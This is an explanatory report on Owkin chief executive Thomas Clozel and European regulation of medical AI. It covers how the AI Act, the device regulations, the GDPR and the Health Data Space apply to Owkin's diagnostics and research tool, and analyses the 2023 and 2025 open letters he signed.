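# Thomas Clozel on the EU AI Act and European rules for medical AI

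## Owkin's products and the European rules that apply to them

Thomas Clozel is a French oncologist and the chief executive of Owkin, which applies artificial intelligence to drug research. He founded the company in 2016 with Gilles Wainrib, a specialist in applied mathematics and machine learning. Clozel has taken part in the debate over how the European Union should regulate AI, chiefly by signing open letters in 2023 and 2025. How much he has at stake in it depends on what Owkin sells, because European law treats a cancer test and a research tool very differently.

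Owkin used to make both drug-research software and diagnostics. Its drug-research software, K Pro, is an AI assistant that pharmaceutical scientists use to explore biological and patient data. The diagnostics analyse digitised microscope slides of tumour tissue. RlapsRisk BC estimates the risk that an early breast cancer will return. MSIntuit CRC checks slides of colorectal cancer for signs of microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of uncorrected DNA errors that affects the choice of treatment and can point to an inherited cancer risk. In 2026 Owkin spun out the diagnostics arm as a separate company, Waiv.

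### How medical software becomes high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. High-risk AI systems are one level below the banned practices, and companies may sell them only if they meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight.

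For a medical product, the classification works like this:

1. The software must be a medical device, or a safety component of one. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) covers devices in general. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746) covers tests on samples taken from the body, including software that analyses them. The purpose the manufacturer states for the product decides the matter, so one image-analysis model can be a device when a company sells it for diagnosis and fall outside device law when the company sells it for research only.
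2. Device law must require a notified body, meaning an independent organisation that checks whether a product meets EU rules before it goes on sale. The IVDR has four risk classes, A to D, and every test in class B or higher needs this check.
3. If both conditions hold, Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes the software high-risk. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws that count for this purpose, and the MDR and IVDR are on the list.

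The classification therefore depends on device law. If legislators moved a kind of software into a device class that needs no notified body, that software would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), even with no change to the AI Act.

An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the new definition, a component that only assists users, speeds up a service or adds convenience does not perform a safety function. This may help the maker of a slide scanner with an AI feature that sorts the work queue, but it does not help Owkin with RlapsRisk BC or MSIntuit CRC, because the AI in those products is itself the device.

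### What the AI Act adds to the device rules

Medical device makers are already heavily regulated, and much of what the AI Act requires will look familiar to them, though the overlap is uneven.

| Subject | MDR and IVDR | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A duty throughout the product's life | Risks to fundamental rights, and risks particular to AI |
| Quality management | A duty | Procedures for handling data and for AI Act compliance |
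| Technical file | A duty | A description of the model, its training and its data, in the same file |
| Performance | Clinical or performance evidence | Stated accuracy measures, and protection against corrupted training data and misleading inputs |
| Training data | No dedicated regime | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, with checks for bias |
| Logs | No general duty | Automatic recording of events while the system runs |
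| Human oversight | Indirect, through usability and instructions | A design that lets a person understand, override and stop the system |
| Hospitals that use the product | Few direct duties | Competent overseers, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months |
| After sale | Surveillance and incident reports | Monitoring of AI Act compliance, and reports of fundamental-rights breaches |

Most of the new work is in the rows on training data, logs and oversight. Training data is probably the hardest, since a developer can add a logging function late in a project but cannot easily go back and collect slides from patients it left out.

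The notified body that assesses the device also examines the AI Act requirements, so the manufacturer does not need two separate approvals and may keep one technical file and one quality system. The amending regulation's preamble describes the two sets of rules as complementary, because the AI Act covers matters, such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour, that general product law does not specifically address. Industry disputes this. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, a paper from the device makers' trade association MedTech Europe, argues for handling the AI requirements within the existing MDR and IVDR assessment, under the specialised notified bodies that already do that work.

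EU institutions accept a more practical complaint, that hardly any harmonised standards exist. Following one of these technical specifications is the easiest way for a manufacturer to show compliance, because it creates a legal presumption of conformity. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

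### The Digital Omnibus and the current dates

The missing standards are one reason the EU changed the timetable. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. Parliament adopted its position on the AI part on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave its approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The resulting regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

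The high-risk duties for medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, the original date for AI in regulated products. For the uses that the Act lists separately in Annex III, such as software that sorts job applications, the date moved sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Both delays are shorter than the two-year "clock-stop" that the 2025 open letter requested.

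A larger question in the negotiations was whether the MDR and IVDR should be in Section A or Section B of Annex I. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, alongside those laws. Products covered by Section B laws keep their high-risk classification, but almost none of the duties apply until legislators or the Commission write those duties into the product law.

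In March 2026 Parliament wanted to abolish Section A and move everything in it to Section B, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary from IPN, a Portuguese technology institute. MedTech Europe reports that the Commission had proposed a delay, with the AI Act still applying directly, and that the Council insisted on parallel requirements. The Council's view prevailed for medical devices. The text in the Official Journal moves only the machinery law to Section B and still names the MDR and IVDR as examples of Section A laws.

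Device makers did get some smaller concessions:

- A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where a Section A law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.
- The Commission must publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on fitting AI checks into existing risk and quality systems.
- Notified bodies under device law may assess high-risk AI, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. On those dates the arrangement ends about six months before the device duties begin, so the bodies will need a designation under the AI Act itself if they are to carry on.
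- All small and medium-sized companies, and no longer only the very smallest, may use a simplified quality system. Any stake that Owkin holds in Waiv matters here, because the EU's definition of a small company counts in the staff of an investor with 25% or more.

Article 2(13) may be the most valuable of these. For example, if the Commission finds the IVDR's rules on risk management equivalent, that duty could shrink for every AI diagnostic. However, no such measure may lower the overall level of protection.

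The question of Section B has come up again in a reform of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. Its full title, given in the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) briefing, shows that it would also amend the list of laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The Commission plans to move both device regulations to Section B. Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but added some changes. The same day TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the move to Section B is still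 in the committee's text. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the reform, so it is not yet law.

The two sides disagree about what patients would lose. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written by the campaign group Health Action International against Parliament's version of the move, argues that devices would keep the high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". It also denies that copying AI Act requirements into the MDR and IVDR would close the gap. MedTech Europe maintains that oversight, data governance and logging would all remain, with a single assessment. Both groups have an interest in the outcome, as do the inspection companies, some of which are paid to act as notified bodies. Which side is right depends largely on the drafting. When legislators moved machinery to Section B, they obliged the Commission to write matching AI requirements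 into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. If they set a similar obligation and date for devices, the industry's description would be roughly right. Otherwise, there could be a period when neither law contains the duties.

### Training on patient data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the data used to train a model, whether or not the result is a medical device. The omnibus on AI leaves the GDPR in place.

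The GDPR prohibits the processing of health data unless a specific exception applies. A company that trains a model on such data needs both a general legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. The exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research, but the research exception depends on EU or national law that provides safeguards, and member states may add their own conditions. A project with hospitals in France, Germany and Spain can therefore face three versions of the rules. The developer and the hospitals must also tell patients how their data will be used (with some exceptions for research), collect only the data they need for that purpose, and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high.

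A hospital that replaces names with codes still has these duties if it holds the key. But in September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the Single Resolution Board, that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone.

The omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act. It allows providers of high-risk systems to exceptionally use sensitive data to find and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. A company might rely on this article to check whether a cancer test works equally well across ethnic groups, but the article does not give general permission to train on patient records.

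Federated learning is a technical answer to part of the problem, and Owkin built much of its early reputation on it. Ordinary training copies records from several hospitals to one place. Federated training sends the model to the records:

1. A central server sends each hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, behind its own security.
3. The hospitals send back the changed model parameters, and no patient records.
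4. The server combines the results into a new model and starts the next round.

In the most common method, the server takes a weighted average, $w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_k$, where $w_k$ is the parameters from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is its number of patients and $n$ is the total number of patients. A hospital with 300 patients counts three times as much as one with 100. In 2023, a team from Owkin and French cancer hospitals reported in *Nature Medicine* that it had used federated learning to train a model that predicts how triple-negative breast cancers respond to chemotherapy.

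Federated learning removes the need for a central pool of records, which improves security and makes hospitals more willing to take part. The legal benefit is smaller, because training inside the hospital is still processing of health data, and the hospital needs a legal basis and a research exception for it. If the company and the hospitals decide together why and how to use the data, they share responsibility for it. Model parameters can also leak training data. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from model updates in some settings, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that developers cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Federated learning also makes one AI Act duty harder to meet. A developer must check its training data for errors and bias, but in a federated project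 it cannot look at the data, so the hospitals have to run the checks.

The European Health Data Space (EHDS), Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will change how companies get access to health data. Most of its rules on reusing health data for research apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genomic data and some other categories from 26 March 2031. A company will apply to a national health data access body for a permit to work on the data inside a secure computing environment, and it may take out only results that contain no personal data. The permitted purposes explicitly include training and testing algorithms for medical devices. Patients can opt out of this reuse.

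For Owkin, this could replace years of negotiation with individual hospitals, but competitors will be able to apply for the same data. Companies that develop health products can also count as data holders, which have a duty to share their data. Whether a company may take a trained model out of the secure environment will depend on whether the model contains personal data, a question that data protection regulators have declined to answer in general terms.

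### A cancer test and a research assistant under the same laws

MSIntuit CRC shows how these laws combine. A pathologist scans a slide of a patient's tumour, and the software identifies cases that are very unlikely to have MSI, so that the laboratory can reserve further tests for the rest. The IVDR applies because the software analyses a sample from the body for a medical purpose. Tests for the screening, diagnosis or staging of cancer are in class C, the IVDR's second-highest risk class, so a notified body must assess the software. That requirement makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

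Charlie Saillard and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that they trained the model on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American archive, and tested it on 600 consecutive patients from outside that archive. The model caught 96% to 98% of tumours with MSI, depending on the scanner, and ruled out MSI in nearly half of the tumours without it. The IVDR already requires evidence of this kind. The AI Act would also require the manufacturer to show that data from an American archive suit European patients, since Article 10 refers to the geographical setting in which people will use the system. Human oversight matters too, because a wrong "no MSI" result can end the search for a treatable or inherited condition, and nobody may notice the error later.

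None of these AI Act duties applies before August 2028, and an unchanged product may be exempt for longer. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties apply can keep selling that model until it makes a significant change to the design. This helps companies whose tests are already on the market, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old model unchanged when a retrained one might serve patients better.

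K Pro faces far fewer requirements. It helps scientists look for drug targets and plan research, and it does not diagnose anyone. Because it has no medical purpose, it is not a medical device, does not need review by a notified body, and is not classified as high-risk under Article 6(1). Annex III does not list drug discovery as a high-risk use either.

K Pro may fall outside the AI Act altogether. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 but not these. Article 2(6) does not limit its exclusion to universities, so a pharmaceutical company's laboratory can plausibly rely on it. But a general tool sold for several purposes does not fit the "sole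 purpose" requirement well, and a customer might also use K Pro to plan a product launch or select patients for a trial.

Losing the exclusion would add fairly few duties for Owkin. K Pro would then be an ordinary AI system, so Owkin would have to support staff in learning about AI (a duty the omnibus softened) and meet transparency requirements, such as making clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. If Owkin itself released a general-purpose AI model, meaning one usable for many tasks, it would have separate documentation and copyright duties. Owkin's duties would increase sharply only if it began to market K Pro's output for decisions about individual patients, because device law would then apply, followed by the AI Act's high-risk rules.

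Nearly all of the AI Act's requirements for Owkin's products apply to the diagnostics, and the company that sells them under its own name has the manufacturer's duties. With the spin-out, that company becomes Waiv, regardless of Owkin's financial interest in it. The GDPR and, from 2029, the EHDS matter most to the daily operations of the business that Clozel still runs.

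## The two open letters Clozel signed

The strongest evidence of Clozel's position on the AI Act comes from two open letters he signed with many other executives. He signed the first in June 2023, when the Act was still a draft, and the second in July 2025, when parts of it already applied.

### June 2023: the draft rules for foundation models

The 2023 letter, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*, is addressed to the European Commission, the European Council and the European Parliament. Mukherjee (2023), writing for Reuters, names three organisers: Cédric O, a former digital minister of France; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of the venture capital firm La Famiglia; and René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus. Shin (2023) reports in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* that they published the letter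 on 30 June with more than 150 signatures. Clozel signed as co-founder and chief executive of Owkin.

Parliament had adopted its version of the Act about two weeks earlier and was about to negotiate a final text with the member states. It had added duties for foundation models, the 2023 term for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, according to Krempl and Hahn in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*. The main objection was that these duties applied whatever the model was for. O told Reuters that the organisers were targeting Parliament because it had moved from a "risk-based approach to a technology-based approach". In other words, the original draft regulated a hiring tool or a cancer test according to the harm it could do, and Parliament now wanted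 to regulate the underlying model as well.

The signatories predicted high compliance costs and liability risks, then an exit of innovative companies and investors, and finally a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States. They gave no figures for any of these.

The signatories wrote of an "undeniable need for proper regulation" and listed three requirements "that must be enforced": a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content, and safety tests before a new model's release. They rejected a detailed statute with a "rigid compliance logic". They wanted the law to state broad principles, and a dedicated EU body of experts, in dialogue with business, to apply those principles and adapt them as the technology and its risks became clearer. They also wanted a transatlantic framework, so that American competitors would face binding rules too.

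The letter calls for a regulator and a "legally binding level playing field", so Krempl and Hahn go too far when they summarise it as a claim that self-regulation by industry would be enough. The letter does not show that Clozel opposes all AI rules.

Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, told Reuters that the signatories had not read the text carefully, had reacted to "a few who have a vested interest in this topic", and were asking for things already in the draft. Krempl and Hahn quote Tudorache as adding that the draft required transparency and "Nothing else". This understated the draft's requirements, which also included finding and reducing risks.

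In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules. Developers of all general-purpose models would have light duties on transparency and copyright, and only developers of the very largest models would also have to test for and manage serious risks. The deal kept Parliament's idea of regulating the model itself, in a weaker form.

The dispute mattered little for Owkin's diagnostics, because a test that analyses tumour slides for one purpose is not a foundation model. The signatories did not object to an older part of the draft that classed such tests as high-risk. They even endorsed a "risk-based approach", the principle that puts a cancer test in a stricter category than a research assistant.

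### July 2025: the clock-stop

The second letter, titled "Stop the Clock", came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. Zu Fürstenberg was again involved, signing on the coalition's behalf. The letter was addressed to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three commissioners, Henna Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné and Valdis Dombrovskis. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 signing executives at publication on 3 July, and the coalition's website now lists 58 names. Clozel was an early signatory, since ActuIA's article *Stop the Clock*, published in the following days, already names him.

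This time the signatories complained about "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". They asked the Commission to propose a two-year clock-stop on the Act's key obligations, to give companies a reasonable time to prepare and legislators time to simplify the rules. The pause would cover the duties for high-risk systems, due to apply in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due in August 2025 even though the accompanying code of practice had not come out.

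In the letter, the signatories gave no example of two overlapping rules and named no duty they wanted removed. They mentioned "detailed proposals" but did not include them. It is also unclear whether their request covered Owkin's tests, because August 2026 was the date only for Annex III uses, while diagnostics had until August 2027. On a narrow reading the request did not cover the tests, but on a broader and probably more natural one it would have moved their date to August 2029.

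The letters' target moved from the content of a draft to the timing of an adopted law. In 2023 the signatories wanted a law of broad principles, with experts filling in the details later. The Act does something similar for high-risk systems, stating general requirements and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. By 2025 the absence of that detail was a main argument for delay. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want flexible rules and still want to know what they are before they apply. But the law the signatories wanted in 2023 would also have carried some risk of leaving companies without the details in time.

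Neither letter discusses medical devices, patient data or the GDPR. The 2025 letter mentions life sciences once, in a list of industries that AI will change, and refers in general terms to "broader digital regulations". Its request covers the high-risk rules that apply to medical AI, but the signatories did not raise problems specific to medical AI, such as the two sets of rules that apply to devices.

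### What the signatures prove

Clozel signed both open letters under his company's name, two years apart. By signing, he publicly supported each letter's main request, so it is safe to say that he opposed Parliament's 2023 rules for foundation models and that in 2025 he wanted a two-year delay.

Clozel's signatures do not show whether he wrote any part of either letter, whether he agreed with every line, or why he signed. Neither letter names its drafters, and he is not among the organisers whom Reuters identified in 2023.

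Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), also signed the 2023 letter. Less than six months later, in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) complained that the agreed rules for foundation models "do not go far enough" and called the minimum standards "toothless". He wanted mandatory adversarial testing for every such model and recommended a ban on the open release of fairly powerful ones. He also rejected the idea that sensible rules would deter innovation, citing an estimate that compliance would cost about 1% of a model's total development costs. Hacker may have changed his mind, or may have signed for the sake of the expert regulator and the safety tests, but either way the letter was a very poor guide to his views.

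A co-founder of the e-commerce software company Mirakl signed the 2025 letter, although Hugo Weber, a Mirakl executive, said the company was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act", according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). Weber objected that the Act did not make clear how much a company can modify an AI system before it takes on a provider's heavier duties, and that regulators in 27 countries were interpreting the rules differently. Clozel's signature does not show whether he had similarly few objections or many more.

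### The Commission's refusal

The Commission turned the request down the next day. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said the Commission had to enforce the deadlines because Parliament and the Council had written them into law. This did not quite answer the letter, because the signatories had asked the Commission to use its power to propose a change in the law.

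The refusal was also less firm than it sounded. Virkkunen had said in early June that a partial postponement should remain an option in case the standards and guidelines were late, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. At the briefing, Regnier offered to discuss the timing of the code of practice and pointed to a simplification package later in the year. Asked about the standards, Regnier said they "will be ready when they will be ready". Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported that in September a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told a parliamentary committee that no "overall moratorium" was being considered. That wording did not rule out a partial delay, which the Commission proposed two months later in the Digital Omnibus.

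### The counter-letter of 9 July 2025

Opponents of a delay replied within a week. Forty-three organisations and nine individuals, most of them academics, signed the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The organisations included Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and Health Action International. The signatories made three main points.

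The first objection was that people would have to wait longer for the Act's safeguards for fundamental rights and consumers. This objection is weaker for Owkin's field than for most high-risk uses, because a cancer test still has to pass the IVDR's checks in the meantime, while recruitment software has no comparable approval regime.

They also argued that reopening a law so soon after its adoption undermines legal certainty, and that even "targeted changes" tend to grow. They cited an earlier simplification package, which they believed had gutted the EU's sustainability rules for companies. Later events partly supported their argument. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would have applied, so companies were unsure of their deadline almost until it arrived. The omnibus also changed more than dates, although some of the changes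 made the Act stricter, including new bans on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent.

The signatories called it "especially regrettable" that parts of industry cited late standards as a reason for delay, because they held industry actors "mainly responsible" for the lateness.

### The argument over missing standards

The signatories of the 2025 letter were right that the standards were not ready. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, summarises a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute based on interviews with 23 AI providers. The two organisations expected most standards at the end of 2025 or in early 2026 and estimated that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement one, which left too little time before August 2026. The study came from interested parties, since General Catalyst led the coalition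 behind the letter and the German AI Association signed it. But their forecast was, if anything, too optimistic, since the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026.

The counter-letter's claim about who caused the delay is harder to support. It cites research on industry's influence over the content of the standards, but gives no evidence that industry delayed them. Smith's expert account, *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes disputes among hundreds of participants over working methods, participation and governance, and a conflict between speed and technical quality. Companies were surely involved in these disagreements.

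Other causes had little to do with them. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point to the technology itself: AI systems behave partly at random, their performance depends on data, and methods for evaluating them are immature. An accuracy figure for a cancer test, for example, means little until someone specifies the patients and the scanner. The timetable was also ambitious. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, more than a year before the final law appeared, and wanted them by April 2025.

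Governments were late too. In *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a European DIGITAL SME Alliance letter written before the postponement, smaller technology companies complained that only eight of the 27 member states had designated the authorities that would supervise the market. When legislators moved the dates, they cited slow national authorities alongside the standards in the preamble, published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

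So industry probably shares the responsibility, but the evidence doesn't show that it is mainly responsible. Even if it were, a small company with no seat on the committees would suffer from a delay that others had caused.

The missing standards are a good reason to delay the high-risk duties but a poor reason to delay the general-purpose rules. For those rules, companies were waiting for a voluntary code, which the Commission published a week after the letter. The missing standards also do not explain why the clock-stop should last two years. The DIGITAL SME Alliance made a request that better matched the problem, asking for a delay until at least August 2027, and in any case until six months after the standards and other support were ready.

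### The clock-stop and the postponement

What legislators enacted in July 2026 was smaller than the request:

| Duties | Original date | With a two-year clock-stop | Enacted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including diagnostics | August 2027 | August 2029, on the broad reading | 2 August 2028 |

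Steptoe confirms that the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. Makers of medical AI got at most one of the two years of delay requested.

It is unclear how much the letter contributed to this. Several governments also wanted a delay, as did dozens of start-ups that had published their own letter a few days earlier. The missing standards would have been a problem even without the letters.

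Opinions differ sharply on simplification, the signatories' other aim. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gained time. The civil society groups behind Amnesty International's *Open Letter* had objected during the negotiations that the Commission's proposal went far beyond technical changes. It is too early to say who is right about medical AI, because the most useful concession, the power to drop AI Act duties that device law already covers, has no effect until the Commission adopts the detailed rules.

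## What Clozel and Owkin say about regulation, data and competition

Outside the two open letters, Clozel has said little in public about AI regulation. He has talked much more about patient data and about the kind of AI in which he thinks Europe can still win.

### The Berlin statement of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, at the Franco-German Summit on Digital Sovereignty in Berlin, Clozel said that "Europe can be number one in biological AI". In the statement, which Owkin published the same day, he accepted that American companies had largely won the race for general-purpose language models, but thought it was still open for "biology-native reasoning systems", meaning models built to reason about biological data. He said Europe's advantages there were "its healthcare systems, its academic excellence, and its unmatched biomedical data".

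The argument has some force. Developers of general language models could collect much of their training text from the public internet, wherever they were based, but nobody can collect tumour slides and treatment histories that way. A company that European hospitals trust therefore has access to data that a richer American rival cannot download. But Clozel offered no comparison to support the word "unmatched". The United States has large collections of its own, and Owkin trained MSIntuit CRC on an American archive. Europe's records may well be better in principle, but far fewer of them are available for developers to use.

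Clozel was also there to promote a project. Owkin, the Gustave Roussy cancer centre near Paris and the Charité Comprehensive Cancer Center in Berlin announced what they called the first pan-European "agentic infrastructure" for biology. Agentic AI carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. The partners planned to start by harmonising and structuring biomedical data from across Europe, and to use that data and agentic systems to power a new reasoning model for research and drug development. They promised results that others could reuse. They were still defining the technical framework and the legal one, which is a significant gap in a project that spans France and Germany. They gave no budget or timetable.

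The summit's theme was independence from foreign technology, but Clozel does not seem to want Owkin to avoid American companies. In January 2026 Owkin made one of its biology agents available through Claude for Healthcare and Life Sciences, from the American company Anthropic. This fits what he said in Berlin. If the Americans have won general-purpose AI, a European specialist can use their models and compete in its own field.

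The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus the day after the summit. Clozel's published statement contains no request to change any law.

### Why Owkin started with federated learning

Clozel gave a much fuller account of European data rules in December 2020, in *AI for Medicine*, an episode of the Futurized podcast hosted by the futurist Trond Arne Undheim. The machine-made transcript is full of errors, so the general sense of his answers is more reliable than the wording.

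Clozel said regulation was one of the things that made good medical data hard to get, and he called the GDPR "the most stringent" of the rules. He said hospitals in the United States openly sell data, while in Europe the GDPR puts many obstacles in the way of such sales. He also doubted that Europeans were comfortable with selling data. He concluded that companies needed a way to learn from data without sharing it, and Owkin used federated learning to do this.

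Clozel did not ask for a softer GDPR, and he rejected a standard argument for trading health data, that anonymised records are harmless. He thought genomic data could never be perfectly anonymous, because so many people have given their DNA to consumer testing companies that someone could match the records.

Privacy law was only part of the reason Owkin used federated learning. Clozel recalled that drug companies struggled to work with academic hospitals and to find the right data, and that he wanted Owkin to connect the two. Drug companies also refused to show one another their molecules. Clozel described MELLODDY as a flagship for Owkin. In that project, which had European funding, ten large drug companies used federated learning to train shared models without revealing their compound libraries. The GDPR does not protect a list of molecules, so the method served to protect commercial secrets,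 and Owkin would have had a use for it even under much looser privacy rules.

### What Clozel has proposed to governments

When Undheim asked what governments could do, Clozel suggested that a state could declare itself the owner of all data produced in its public hospitals, and perhaps let patients opt out. He argued that nobody knows who owns a scan that taxpayers paid for. State ownership would end the confusion and give the country a well-organised asset for research, but patients could no longer sell their data. He admitted that this was "not a very liberal choice" and expected some protest in France.

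This is probably the most specific policy idea Clozel has put forward in his own name, though he raised it in conversation and did not campaign for it. He was not entirely consistent about it, since later in the episode he predicted that many patients would own their data and sell it, which his proposal would have prevented.

French law already rules out part of that prediction. The public health code bans the sale of identifiable health data even with the patient's consent, according to an opinion on digital health by CESE (2025), the assembly that advises the French government and parliament on economic and social questions. The EHDS, with its duty to share and its opt-out, will deliver much of what Clozel wanted from state ownership without changing who owns the data. It also addresses his fear that insurers would use the data to set premiums. According to CESE, the regulation prohibits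 reuse that would exclude someone from an insurance contract, and a French law of 1989 stops insurers from raising a customer's premium because that person's health has changed.

Clozel's other point for public authorities was that health insurers were not paying for diagnoses made by AI, which he called a big problem for companies in the field. He made no similar complaint about product approval. As far as one can tell from the transcript, he expected the market to mature once AI tools were ready for approval by the American and European regulators, so he seems to have thought customers wanted their approval.

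### The agreement with Estonia

On 29 September 2026 Owkin announced a collaboration with Metrosert, Estonia's state-owned applied research organisation, to evaluate how K Pro can help approved researchers work with Estonian health data inside secure national infrastructure. They will start with selected patient groups and explore further areas such as cancer, where Estonia could link clinical records, images, molecular data and treatment outcomes. Clozel described the aim as "using sovereign AI to turn national biomedical data into scientific discovery".

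Owkin and Metrosert did not define "sovereign AI". Here it seems to mean that the state keeps control of the data while a foreign company supplies the software, a fairly modest kind of sovereignty. The EHDS will require a similar arrangement across the EU from 2029.

The Estonian agreement and the Berlin project imply that Owkin is content to work under public control of the data, at least where that control comes with access. They are not policy proposals and do not show what Clozel thinks the law should be, since a company may sign such an agreement because it admires the rules or because it has no alternative.

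A third project brings K Pro closer to patient care, where medical device law could begin to apply to it. In July 2026 Gustave Roussy announced that it would test K Pro in its clinical and research work, to produce insights that "clinicians and scientists can act on" (Gustave Roussy, 2026).

### The laws he does not mention

In these interviews and statements Clozel never mentions the AI Act, the device regulations or Chinese competitors. The podcast predates the Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. He may have discussed these subjects in other appearances. He spoke to France 24's *As Europe aims for 'digital sovereignty'* (2025) on the day of the Berlin summit. According to Owkin (2025), he appeared on EY's French-language podcast "Grow Fast, Now What?" in February 2025. DLD's *Thomas Clozel* also lists a panel on AI in biology that he joined in Munich in January 2025. The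 organisers' descriptions of these appearances do not mention regulation, but they are short and could easily leave out a brief remark.

### What Owkin colleagues have said

Meriem Sefta, then Owkin's chief diagnostic officer, and Yedidia Levy-Zauberman, its senior vice president of public affairs, discussed the AI Act with Medtech Insight in autumn 2024, two months after the Act entered into force (*‘Unicorn’ Startup Owkin On EU’s AI Act, Funding Needs*, 2024). Owkin was still working through the final text. The interview covered how the company was adapting, the opportunity the Act presented, funding, and what Europe needed next. Its headline includes the remark that "Europe doesn't want to be under-competitive". Nine months later Clozel signed the request for a two-year delay, which can be consistent with seeing the Act as an opportunity, given how late the standards were.

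Levy-Zauberman has also argued for access to data. In a hearing before France's advisory council, he described patient data as a kind of "raw material" for new medicines, above all for precision therapies, according to CESE's *Les données des patients sont la matière première du développement* (2024). In its own opinion, adopted the following year, the council insists that health data must remain a common good. The two descriptions can coexist, but they suggest different default rules, because people usually expect to buy a raw material and expect a common good to be managed for everyone who contributed to it.

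After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Levy-Zauberman wrote in Owkin's *Driving innovation in AI for healthcare* (2025) that AI was "a public health priority" and that governments urgently needed to include it in their health strategies. He was asking for political attention and did not name any rule that stood in the way. He is the person at Owkin most likely to name one, since the company hired him to work with governments and regulators on the adoption of machine learning (Owkin, 2022).

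### Does regulation hold European health AI back?

The claim in the open letters, that regulation makes European AI companies less competitive, combines several laws that have very different histories.

The AI Act cannot explain the American lead that Clozel conceded in Berlin, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly three years before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The high-risk duties for medical devices have not started yet, so any harm they have done to device makers must come from people anticipating them, for instance if investors stay away or a start-up spends money preparing for rules that later change. That harm is possible but hard to measure. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, told a conference in Munich that companies already complying with the MDR could expect "more of the same", as Clinical Trials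 Arena (2025) reported. This is more reassuring for an established manufacturer than for a start-up that has never been through a device assessment.

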